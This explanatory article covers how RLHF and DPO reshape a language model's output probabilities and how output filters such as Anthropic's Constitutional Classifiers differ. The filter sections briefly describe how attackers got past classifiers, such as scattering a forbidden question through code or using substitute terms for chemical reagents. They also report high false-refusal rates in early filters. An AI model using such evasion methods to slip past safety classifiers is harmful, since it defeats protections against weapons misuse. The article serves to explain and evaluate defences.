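# What reinforcement learning from human feedback changes in a language model, and how it differs from filtering outputs

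## How a language model writes, and how human preferences are trained into it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of what it writes. People compare outputs, and the training makes outputs like the ones they dislike less probable. Because the resulting chatbot avoids some kinds of text, RLHF is often mistaken for a content filter, which screens a model's outputs without changing the model.

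### Writing one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software that runs the model draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end.

The numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities are its weights. Modern models have billions to trillions of them, according to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies his textbook on RLHF. The model contains no list of approved or banned sentences. Training a model means changing its weights.

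The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the model writes that exact reply with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. If training cuts the second token's probability to 0.02 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probability of the reply falls to 0.009. Products over hundreds of tokens become very small, so the mathematics of training uses logarithms. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

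### From base model to example answers

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token, on text from the web, books and code. Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), gives 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more as the usual amount. The resulting base model continues text without any particular tendency to answer questions. The book shows this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida and finally to calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the right name but differed in what they were likely to write around it.

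The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts together with good example answers and adjust the weights so that each token of the example becomes more probable:

loss = − sum over t of log P(token t of the example answer | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

Training on example answers reduces a number called the loss, which falls as the example answer becomes more likely. The objective is the same as for the base model, but Lambert's *Lecture 2* describes two practical differences. Usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to respond to prompts but not to write them. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, is also ten to a hundred times lower than in the base model's training.

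Supervised fine-tuning can train a model to give a particular answer, but its loss has no term for answers the developer wants to discourage. Preference training adds one, using examples of what to avoid, and evaluates each response as a whole.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Judging which of two poems is better is easier than writing a good one, and far easier than defining "good" in a formula. So a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The better response explains that air molecules scatter shorter wavelengths of sunlight more than longer ones, while the worse one ends with "it's basically just physics". Collecting such choices at scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, according to the RLHF Book, which adds that as of 2026 no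 open model comes with fully open human preference data. Outsiders therefore have little way to check which judgements went into a model.

Raters cannot sit beside the model and judge every response it writes in training, so developers fit a second model to predict their choices. This reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score r, for a prompt and a response. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

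P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Suppose response a scores 2 and response b scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers a is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes − log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the comparisons. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose a and 1.31 if the rater chose b, and training changes the scores more after a wrong prediction than after a right one. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It is approximate because people disagree with one another and it reduces all their reasons to one number.

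The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it at 73%. Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo*, a toy version that runs on artificial choices, makes the same point. A score of 2 therefore has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other responses, and the fitting procedure doesn't set a level below which a response becomes unacceptable.

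### Reinforcement learning against the score

Now the language model itself changes. In each round it writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. The family of algorithms that made RLHF popular uses the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). In its simplest form the update is:

change in weights ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log P(y | x)

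Here x is the prompt, y is the response the model has just written, R is its score and b is a baseline, such as the average score in the batch. The gradient, ∇ log P(y | x), gives the rate at which the log-probability of that response changes as each weight increases. The update moves the weights to make the response more probable if it scored above the baseline and less probable if it scored below, and the size of the update is proportional to the gap.

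Say the model writes four responses to one prompt and they score 3, 1, 1 and −1. The average score, 1, is the baseline, and subtracting it gives multipliers of +2, 0, 0 and −2. The update raises the probability of the best response, lowers that of the worst, and doesn't directly push the other two. Without the baseline, it would push up all three responses with positive scores. Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy, and Lambert proves in *Lecture 3* that it leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one.

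The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the update reaches every token. The simplest algorithms give all the tokens the same credit or blame, including harmless words in a bad answer, and rely on many repetitions to separate the tokens that mattered from those that didn't. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for its early RLHF models, trains another model to estimate how promising each token was and limits how far any one step can move the probabilities. The process is gradual in both cases. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes runs of thousands or even millions of batches, with changes to the weights in between. A response that the model never writes during these runs never receives a score, so its probability changes only as a side effect of updates based on other responses.

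The reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and an algorithm that maximizes its score will find its mistakes. Left alone, the training can settle on degenerate or repetitive text that scores well and that nobody would want to read. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the language model as it was when this stage began, usually straight after supervised fine-tuning. This copy is the reference model, and the training pays a cost for moving away from it:

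maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses the trained model writes, of log P(y | x) under the trained model minus log P(y | x) under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. In practice, software computes the difference token by token. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gave it 0.2, the difference is log 2, or about 0.69, and with β at 0.1 the KL penalty lowers the reward by about 0.07. The larger β is, the more the penalty counts relative to the score, and the closer the model stays to its starting point.

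### Training on the comparisons directly

The trade-off between score and penalty has an exact solution, in which each response keeps its probability under the reference model, reweighted by its reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around in 2023. If the best model follows from the rewards, then the rewards can also be read off the model: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is β times the log of how much likelier the trained model makes it than the reference model does. That extra term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

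loss = − log σ( β log [P(c) / P_ref(c)] − β log [P(d) / P_ref(d)] )

In this formula, c is the chosen response and d the rejected one, P is the probability under the model in training, P_ref is the probability under the reference model, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The two models start out identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to 0.63, so training keeps raising the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. This method uses no separate reward model, and the model does not have to generate text during training.

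DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. The loss depends on the gap between the two ratios, and Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that this gap can also widen when both probabilities fall and the rejected one falls faster. He shows a training run of a small model, Olmo 1B, in which the gap grew while the log-probability of the chosen responses drifted down. DPO is much simpler than reinforcement learning and takes much less compute, and Lambert estimates that it reaches 80% or more of the final performance. He thinks reinforcement learning generally gives better results but calls the evidence mixed.

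### Who or what gives the feedback now

The sequence of example answers, reward model and reinforcement learning became standard with InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 example answers and 100,000 comparisons. Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million of each. Lambert notes in a March 2026 talk, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, that much of what is called human feedback now comes from AI raters, which are models that read the two responses and pick one. The formulas above are the same whether a person or a model makes the choice, so the effect on the weights has the same form, but the preferences trained into the model are now partly another model's.

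Some tasks can be scored without human judgment. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code against tests, and use the result as R in the same policy-gradient update. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has taken a growing share of computing power in recent years. Because the check is exact, there are fewer ways to get a high reward without solving the task, so developers often weaken or drop the KL penalty. Lambert gives DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, as an example of a model trained without a reference model.

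No test suite can establish that a reply is insulting, or that it gives dangerous advice in a friendly tone, so automatic checks do not replace human preferences for judging such replies. Zhang, in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, also separates the two, and assigns helpfulness and safety to RLHF, typically with a learned reward model. Lambert's impression in 2026 is that work on human preferences continues but is developing far more slowly than the rest of the field.

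### What remains when training ends

During reinforcement learning, a developer may run four models at once: the model being trained, the reward model, the reference model and, with PPO, a model that rates individual tokens. Afterwards the developer deploys the trained model, which normally runs without the reward model. It generates text the same way the base model did, by computing probabilities for the next token, drawing one and repeating, but its changed weights produce different probabilities. The response goes to the user unchecked unless the developer adds a filter, which is a separate component that inspects text.

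An exception is best-of-N sampling, which *Reward Modeling*, a 2025 tutorial, lists among the uses of a reward model. The language model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Here the scoring happens after the writing and doesn't change the language model's weights. But the procedure always returns a response, so if all N are bad, the user gets the least bad one.

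## How preference training shifts the probabilities of outputs

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trades reward against distance from the reference model. For a single prompt, one probability distribution over responses is optimal, and it can be derived in a few lines of algebra. It gives each response a probability that depends on its probability under the reference model, its reward and β.

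### The best probabilities under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt, and let y stand for any response the model could write to it. With P for the model in training, P_ref for the reference model and r for the reward, as before, training tries to maximize

J = sum over y of P(y) × r(y) − β × sum over y of P(y) × log [P(y) / P_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. Because r(y) is the same as β × log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

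J = − β × sum over y of P(y) × log [ P(y) / (P_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

This has almost the form of a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the products P_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to one, so they aren't probabilities. Call their total Z and divide each of them by it:

P*(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The values of P* do add up to one, and the objective becomes

J = β log Z − β × KL(P ‖ P*)

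Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, which all stay fixed during training. So β log Z is a constant, and J can rise only if the divergence from P* shrinks. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when P and P* are identical, so P* is the model that maximizes J. Huang derives the formula this way in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*. The note is informal and unreviewed, but this part is standard algebra.

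Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same result with calculus. At the optimum, the quantity r(y) − β log [P(y) / P_ref(y)] has the same value for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise J. A response with a high reward therefore gains probability until the penalty on it offsets its extra reward.

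### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt. Response A is good, B is insulting and C gives dangerous advice. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the reward model scores them 2, 0 and −2.

With β at 0.5, the factors exp(r/β) are exp(4), or about 54.6, for A, 1 for B, and exp(−4), or about 0.018, for C. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 27.3, 0.3 and 0.0037. Their sum, Z, is about 27.6, and dividing by it gives new probabilities of 0.989 for A, 0.011 for B and 0.00013 for C. C has gone from one response in five to about one in 7,500. If users send this prompt 10 million times, the model would still write C about 1,330 times on average.

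The result depends heavily on β:

| | A | B | C | Expected number of Cs in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2,000,000 |
| β = 2 | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 425,000 |
| β = 1 | 0.919 | 0.075 | 0.0067 | 67,300 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.00013 | 1,330 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.000000045 | 0.45 |

In the last row C is down to about 4.5 in 100 million.

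A response gains probability only if its reward is above β log Z, which is about 1.66 when β is 0.5. B has a reward of zero, so it loses most of its probability. Even a fourth response with a reward of 1.5, if it were too rare to affect Z, would become less likely because A has a higher reward. As with the reward model's predictions, only differences between scores affect the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every reward multiplies Z and each product by the same factor.

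The ratio of two probabilities makes this plain, because Z cancels:

P*(a) / P*(b) = [P_ref(a) / P_ref(b)] × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Training multiplies the odds between two responses by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. The odds of A against C start at 2.5 to 1, and A's reward is 4 higher than C's. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds by exp(8), about 2,980, which raises them to roughly 7,450 to 1. Halving β to 0.25 squares that factor and raises the odds to about 22 million to 1.

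The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so a response with a positive probability under the reference model also has a positive probability under P*, however low its reward. Huang describes undesired outputs as shrunk but not truncated. C would fall to zero only if the reward were minus infinity, and a reward model fitted to people's comparisons gives finite scores.

How far the probability of C falls also depends on the prompt. Suppose a differently worded request leads the reference model to write C 99.9% of the time and A 0.1% of the time. With the same rewards and β at 0.5, the trained model would still write C about one time in four. Training shifts the odds toward A by the same factor of 2,980, but they start at 999 to 1 in favor of C. Huang suggests, as a rough intuition, that such prompts are one reason a trained model can still produce harmful text at close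 to the base model's rate.

### The reference model as a prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. The rule multiplies the hypothesis's earlier probability, called the prior, by how well the hypothesis accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results so the probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that Bayesian inference is the right way to understand RLHF. The reference model supplies the prior, and exp(r/β) weights each response by the evidence that people like it.

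The paper's appendix interprets the evidence literally. If the reward r of a text is the logarithm of the probability that the text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then exp(r) is that probability. P* is then the distribution of texts the reference model would write, given that they are inoffensive.

Subtracting 2 from the reward of each of the three responses leaves the trained model's probabilities unchanged. With β at 0.5, the factors become 1 for A, 0.018 for B and 0.00034 for C. A judge who approved the reference model's responses at these rates would accept all the As, 1.8% of the Bs and 0.034% of the Cs. Of the approved responses, 98.9% would be As and 0.013% would be Cs, the same shares as in the trained model. The 1,330 Cs correspond to the few Cs this judge would approve.

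Korbak and colleagues also consider absolute rules. A developer might want a dialogue system never to write a curse word but to behave normally otherwise. In place of exp(r/β), the target would then use a factor of 0 for any text containing a curse and 1 for everything else. Texts containing curses would have zero probability, and all other texts would keep their relative probabilities. The simplest way to sample from this target is filtering, in which software discards each unacceptable sample and draws another. Filtering doesn't change the model's weights, and in the example a filter that recognized every C would let none through.

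The paper mainly explains why the objective includes a KL penalty. Without the penalty, J is just the average reward, which a model maximizes by always writing the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it follows from the objective, so it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers had seen milder forms of it in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, where training on reward alone made text less fluent and more repetitive.

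Collapse may not always be bad. Korbak and colleagues grant that, for translation and summarization, one can argue that a model should always give the single best answer. But they argue that a full distribution over outputs also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often a poor one. More broadly, they attribute RLHF's success to the KL penalty, because reinforcement learning without it degenerates, while a related method that minimizes a KL divergence without reinforcement learning gets comparable results. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak's later thesis (2024), treats RLHF as a special case of a wider family of methods that train a model to match a target distribution.

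The claim about degeneration describes where training would end, but practical runs stop well before that point. Reasoning models trained with little or no penalty are still useful, at least where a program can check the answers. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their account gives little guidance on choosing training settings. It also doesn't explain why the average reward in Anthropic's RLHF experiments rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence.

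### Where real training departs from the formula

In the Bayesian account, training can go wrong in two distinct ways. The target P* can be a poor description of what people want, or training can fail to reach that target.

The target is only as accurate as its rewards, which come from people who often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement between annotators of 68% in an early summarization project and 72% for InstructGPT. The exponential magnifies any error in the reward model's scores. With β at 0.5, if the reward model scores C at 0 when the right score is −2, the optimum gives C a probability of 0.0072, which is 54 times too high. If it scores C at 2, as it would a good answer, training that followed the formula exactly would raise the probability of this dangerous answer from 0.20 to 0.28.

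Training may not reach the target, P*. P* is a list of probabilities, and there may be no setting of the model's weights that produces it. Practical algorithms such as PPO also work on approximations of J, and Fan avoids claiming that they reach the exact optimum. Developers have limited budgets, so they stop training after some number of steps. By then, the probabilities of common responses may have moved most of the way to their targets, and those of other responses hardly at all.

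The derivation also considers only one prompt, and each prompt has its own P* and Z. Actual training uses a sample of prompts, and the updates for all of them change the same weights. An update on one prompt therefore changes the probabilities on others, including prompts that never appeared in training, and the formula doesn't determine how. A model that has learned to refuse to explain how to steal a car may also refuse to explain how to steal a bicycle, and it may also refuse to help a driver who has locked the keys in theirs. Developers rely on the first kind of generalization because they can't train on every request users will make.

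Recipes without a KL penalty have a different optimum from P*, one that gives C a probability of exactly zero because C is not the highest-scoring response. But a language model computes its token probabilities with exponentials, so in a finite number of steps C's probability can approach zero without reaching it. How much probability C keeps depends on how long the run lasts and how often the updates lower it.

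### Why rare bad outputs get few corrections

A policy-gradient update directly lowers the probability of a response only when the model has just generated that response. Otherwise, the response can become less likely only indirectly, because other responses gain probability at its expense or because the model has learned to avoid similar text.

Direct corrections therefore become rarer as training succeeds. In a batch of 500 responses to the example prompt, the reference model would write C about 100 times. Once the probability of C falls to 0.00013, C appears about once in 15 batches, and at 4.5 in 100 million, about once in 44,000 batches.

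By then the objective is also almost flat. With β at 0.5, the highest possible value of J is about 1.659. If a model wrote C ten times as often as the optimum, with A and B still in the right proportions, J would be only 0.0009 lower. Going from 1,330 to 13,300 dangerous answers in 10 million barely changes the average score.

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) propose a way to make undesirable outputs less likely. They are concerned about rare failures because a chatbot may answer billions of queries, and a failure that occurs once in a million responses would then occur thousands of times.

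Very small probabilities are normally hard to measure, because it takes an enormous number of samples to see a rare event even once. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their experiment very small. They trained DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, on the single prompt "This man is a" and let it write at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier. They counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a short list of mostly swear words. With at most two tokens per output, they could calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly by going through the roughly 50,000 possible first tokens.

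Standard methods, including PPO, quickly reduced the total probability of bad outputs early in training, but it fell little after that. A method meant to fix this reduced the probability much further, yet its average reward was nearly the same, so the average reward could not be used to detect the problem.

The experiment also produced a small case of collapse. By the end of these runs, which had no KL penalty, the model typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor", which the toxicity classifier happened to score well. When Zhao and colleagues added a strong KL penalty, the outputs became varied again and included "good man", "world leader" and "college professor".

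Their remedy, called RePULSe, trains a second language model alongside the first. The second model's job is to produce the bad outputs that the first has almost stopped writing. Its target is the reweighting formula with the sign of the reward reversed:

target(y) ∝ P(y) × exp(− r(y)/τ)

Here P(y) is the first model's current probability for the response, and τ plays the same role as β. The target favours responses with low rewards, especially those that the first model is still relatively likely to write. In the three-response example, the trained probabilities are 0.989, 0.011 and 0.00013. With τ set to 0.5, the reversed formula exactly restores the original probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A helper that matched this target would produce response C in one sample out of five, compared with one in 7,500 for the trained model.

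Each training step then has two parts. The first model writes responses and gets the usual policy-gradient update. The helper also writes responses, which the software weights by how closely they fit the target, and a second update directly lowers their probability under the first model. Zhao and colleagues found that setting the strength of this second update too high lowered the average score, while setting it too low left more bad outputs.

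In an earlier version of the idea, Zhao and colleagues applied an ordinary policy-gradient update to the bad samples, using their average reward as the baseline. This failed because the less bad outputs scored above the baseline, so the update raised their probability, and the model soon learned to write poor responses that were not the very worst.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the method in two larger settings. SmolLM-135M-Instruct, which has 135 million weights, wrote up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion, wrote up to 100. They trained both models with a KL penalty on 20,000 prompts, some of them attempts to get harmful answers. Exact calculation was no longer possible, so they sampled responses to new prompts and counted those with a reward below a strict cutoff.

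With a KL penalty, the optimum P* still gives bad outputs some probability, so any model that produces them less often than P* does must score lower on J. The difference can be tiny. In the example, removing C altogether would lower J by just 0.00007. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared methods by their trade-off between J and the frequency of bad outputs. RePULSe improved the trade-off in both settings, although with the smaller model the advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already rare. Every method had the same number of samples, but RePULSe uses half of its samples on the helper, so its main model received half as many updates.

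These results support the explanation that standard training stalls because it samples too few bad outputs. They are weaker evidence about how often people would object to an output, because the reward model that guided the training was also used to determine which outputs counted as bad. If it gave a dangerous answer a high score, the method would neither make that answer less likely nor count it as bad. Zhao and colleagues also set strict cutoffs to avoid counting text that was merely irrelevant or nonsensical, accepting that this would miss some undesired outputs.

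The advantage also depended on training for long enough. With weaker KL penalties, where a model takes longer to settle, RePULSe could beat standard methods that made the same number of passes over the prompts, but it did much worse than those that made twice as many. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to win with enough computing power, but they didn't have the resources to check.

They also haven't tried it on a model as large as the ones companies deploy. A bigger, better-trained model may produce so few bad outputs from the start that the helper has little to learn from. And if the helper worked at that scale, the developer would own a capable model trained to produce harmful text, which could do serious damage if someone stole or leaked it.

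## What an output filter is, and why RLHF is mistaken for one

An output filter is a component, separate from a language model's weights, that checks the model's output before the user sees it. It passes the output on, blocks it, or replaces it. The model still produces undesired outputs as often as it did without the filter, but fewer of them reach the user.

### From word lists to trained classifiers

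The simplest filter is a list of banned words. Software compares each word of a response with the list and withholds the response if it finds a match. This takes very little computation, and anyone can read the list to see what it bans. But a list that contains "kill" blocks advice on how to kill a frozen computer program, and it lets through instructions for a poisoning that never use the word. It also misses deliberate misspellings.

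A trained classifier scores a whole text by how likely it is to be undesired. The developer picks a threshold, and software blocks whatever scores above it. A lower threshold catches more bad text but also blocks more good text.

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) describes an early output filter. When a safety classifier detected unsafe text, the system sent the user an unrelated remark in place of the chatbot's reply. Raters found the filtered chatbot about as engaging as the unfiltered one. The smaller of two classifiers scored 90.7 out of 100 on a standard test. The score combines how much of the unsafe text a classifier catches with how often the text it flags is actually unsafe. On conversations in which people had tried to get a bot to produce unsafe text, the same classifier scored 61.0, and the larger one, more than twice its size, did no better.

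Chatbots now usually show their text as they write it. A filter that ran only on finished responses would make the user wait, so developers build streaming filters, which rescore the text after each new token and can stop it mid-sentence.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures for a filter of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get it to answer nearly every forbidden question in a given field, here chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

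The classifiers' training data started from a "constitution", a set of rules in plain English that lists forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers for every category. Software then made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks. The classifiers, which are themselves language models, learned from the expanded set. Adding examples based on the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40%, because they taught the classifiers to distinguish forbidden chemistry from ordinary chemistry.

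The system has two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the response and estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete response will be harmful. It applies a simple rule:

stop at the first token t for which P(whole response is harmful | tokens 1 to t) > threshold

The system can't take back a decision to stop. Training therefore gradually replaces each token's own score with the highest score so far, which penalizes even a single false alarm in a harmless text. The system can also stop a response too late. In 1.17% of the 10,000 responses to attacks that Sharma and colleagues checked, the user would have received harmful material before the cut.

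Anthropic invited 405 people to break the first prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively took part. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that produced answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a commercial product.

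An improved version used smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons only. Sharma and colleagues tested it on automated attacks of types absent from its training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted 14% of them with its safety training alone and 95% with the filters added. On 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and they added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. People in the bounty program had adjusted their attacks after each failure, but no one did so in this test, so 95% is probably too high for a determined attacker.

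The false alarms are also uneven across subjects, and the average of 0.38 points understates them for chemistry. The model itself declined 3.6% of users' chemistry questions, and the filters blocked another 3.4%. On GPQA, a test of very difficult science questions, the filters blocked 26% of the chemistry section.

Another comparison separated the effect of the filters from that of the model's training. On a sample of prompts from the bounty program, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without harmlessness training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The prompts came from people attacking a model that already had safety training, so they are poor evidence of how much that training changes responses to ordinary requests.

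### The 2026 successor

In further testing, attackers found two ways around the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some scattered the pieces of a forbidden question through computer code and told the model to reassemble and answer it. Others had the model use substitute terms, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. The output classifier read only the response, so it did not see what the terms stood for. Such tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one trick and to 49% under another.

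The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needed less compute in front and sent only suspicious exchanges on to the exchange classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer quickly discarded the easy cases with little compute.

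In the final version the first layer is a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them:

probability of harm = σ(W · activations + b)

Here W and b are numbers learned from labeled examples, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Averaging over recent tokens keeps one odd value from stopping a response. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second layer, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combined the probe's and classifier's scores.

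| System | Computing cost, old filters = 100 | Serious breaches found | Real traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious breach here is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The new filters use 3.5% as much compute as the old ones. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the extra compute at roughly 1% of what the model itself uses on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

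The same summary compares the new block rate of 0.05% with 0.38% in 2025. But the rebuilt version of the old design blocked only 0.073%, so the new architecture can account for only a small part of the drop. Finding one breach in 198,000 attempts is encouraging but not conclusive, since the old design's rate would have produced just three or four. Expert attackers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

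### The three responses behind a filter

In the earlier example, A is good, B is insulting and C is dangerous. Here the answers come from the reference model, with no preference training. Each letter now stands for a kind of answer with many possible wordings, since a classifier gives identical text an identical score. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the Cs, 90% of the Bs and, by mistake, 1% of the As.

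| | Model writes | Filter blocks | Users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| B | 30% | 27% | 3% |
| C | 20% | 19.8% | 0.2% |
| Block message | | | 47.3% |

The filter cut the number of Cs that reach users from 2 million to 20,000 in 10 million requests. Its users also get a block message almost half the time, because the model behind it hasn't improved and still writes C a fifth of the time. Preference training with β at 0.5 left about 1,330 Cs and gave nearly everyone a good answer, but that figure assumed that the rewards were accurate and that training reached its optimum exactly.

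The two methods differ in more than their numbers:

| | Preference training | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | On the weights, before the model goes into use | On the text, each time the model writes |
| What it works from | Judgements of responses to training prompts | The actual response, sometimes with the prompt or the model's activations |
| Do the model's weights change? | Yes | No |
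| What travels with a copy of the weights | The new probabilities | Nothing |
| How it fails | A prompt makes the undesired output likely again | The classifier misses bad text or blocks good text, or someone runs the model without it |
| How to change a rule | Train the model again | Retrain the classifier or move the threshold |

A filter can also fail when its classifier works correctly. In the 2025 bounty program, Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the text. Preference training can't fail in this way, because it adds no separate component that has to be connected to the model. But a developer can replace a filter in response to a new attack without changing the model, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues chose filters over more fine-tuning. In their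 early experiments, training a model on successful attacks in one format, such as prose, did not reliably protect it in another, such as code.

### Cases near the border

By definition, an output filter inspects the text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Several common techniques do only one of these, or do both and still behave much like preference training.

Resampling is the hardest to classify. Instead of showing a block message, the system discards the text and has the model try again until a response passes. With the filter above, 52.7% of drafts pass, so the system needs about 1.9 drafts per answer. Users see A 93.9% of the time, B 5.7% and C 0.38%, which is each response's passing share divided by 0.527. More Cs get through than before, about 38,000 in 10 million answers, because every blocked draft leads to another draft that might be a C the filter misses.

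The filter approves responses at the same fixed rates as the earlier judge, so a model trained to its optimum with β at 0.5 and rewards of about −0.005, −1.15 and −2.30 would write A, B and C in the same proportions as the filtered system. A user could not tell the two systems apart from their answers. Someone with a copy of the weights could, because without the filter the trained model would write C about 0.4% of the time and the other model 20%. Resampling is therefore filtering, even though it can produce the same results as training.

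The match becomes exact for a perfect filter. Let the allowed responses have a reward of 0 and the forbidden ones a reward of −R, and let a be the total probability of allowed responses under the reference model. The formula then gives

P*(y) = P_ref(y) / [a + (1 − a) × exp(−R/β)] if y is allowed

P*(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(−R/β) / [a + (1 − a) × exp(−R/β)] if y is forbidden

As R grows, exp(−R/β) approaches zero, so the probability of each allowed response approaches P_ref(y)/a and that of each forbidden response approaches zero. This limit is the reference distribution conditioned on the response being allowed. A perfect filter with resampling produces the same distribution, as in Korbak and colleagues' curse-word example.

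If only C is forbidden, a is 0.8 and the limit is 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B. With β at 0.5 and R at 4, about 840 of 10 million responses are still C. With R at 10, about one in 2 billion is. A perfect filter lets no Cs through, but if a prompt makes the model write C 99.9% of the time, getting an acceptable answer takes a thousand drafts on average. If every possible response is forbidden, the loop never ends.

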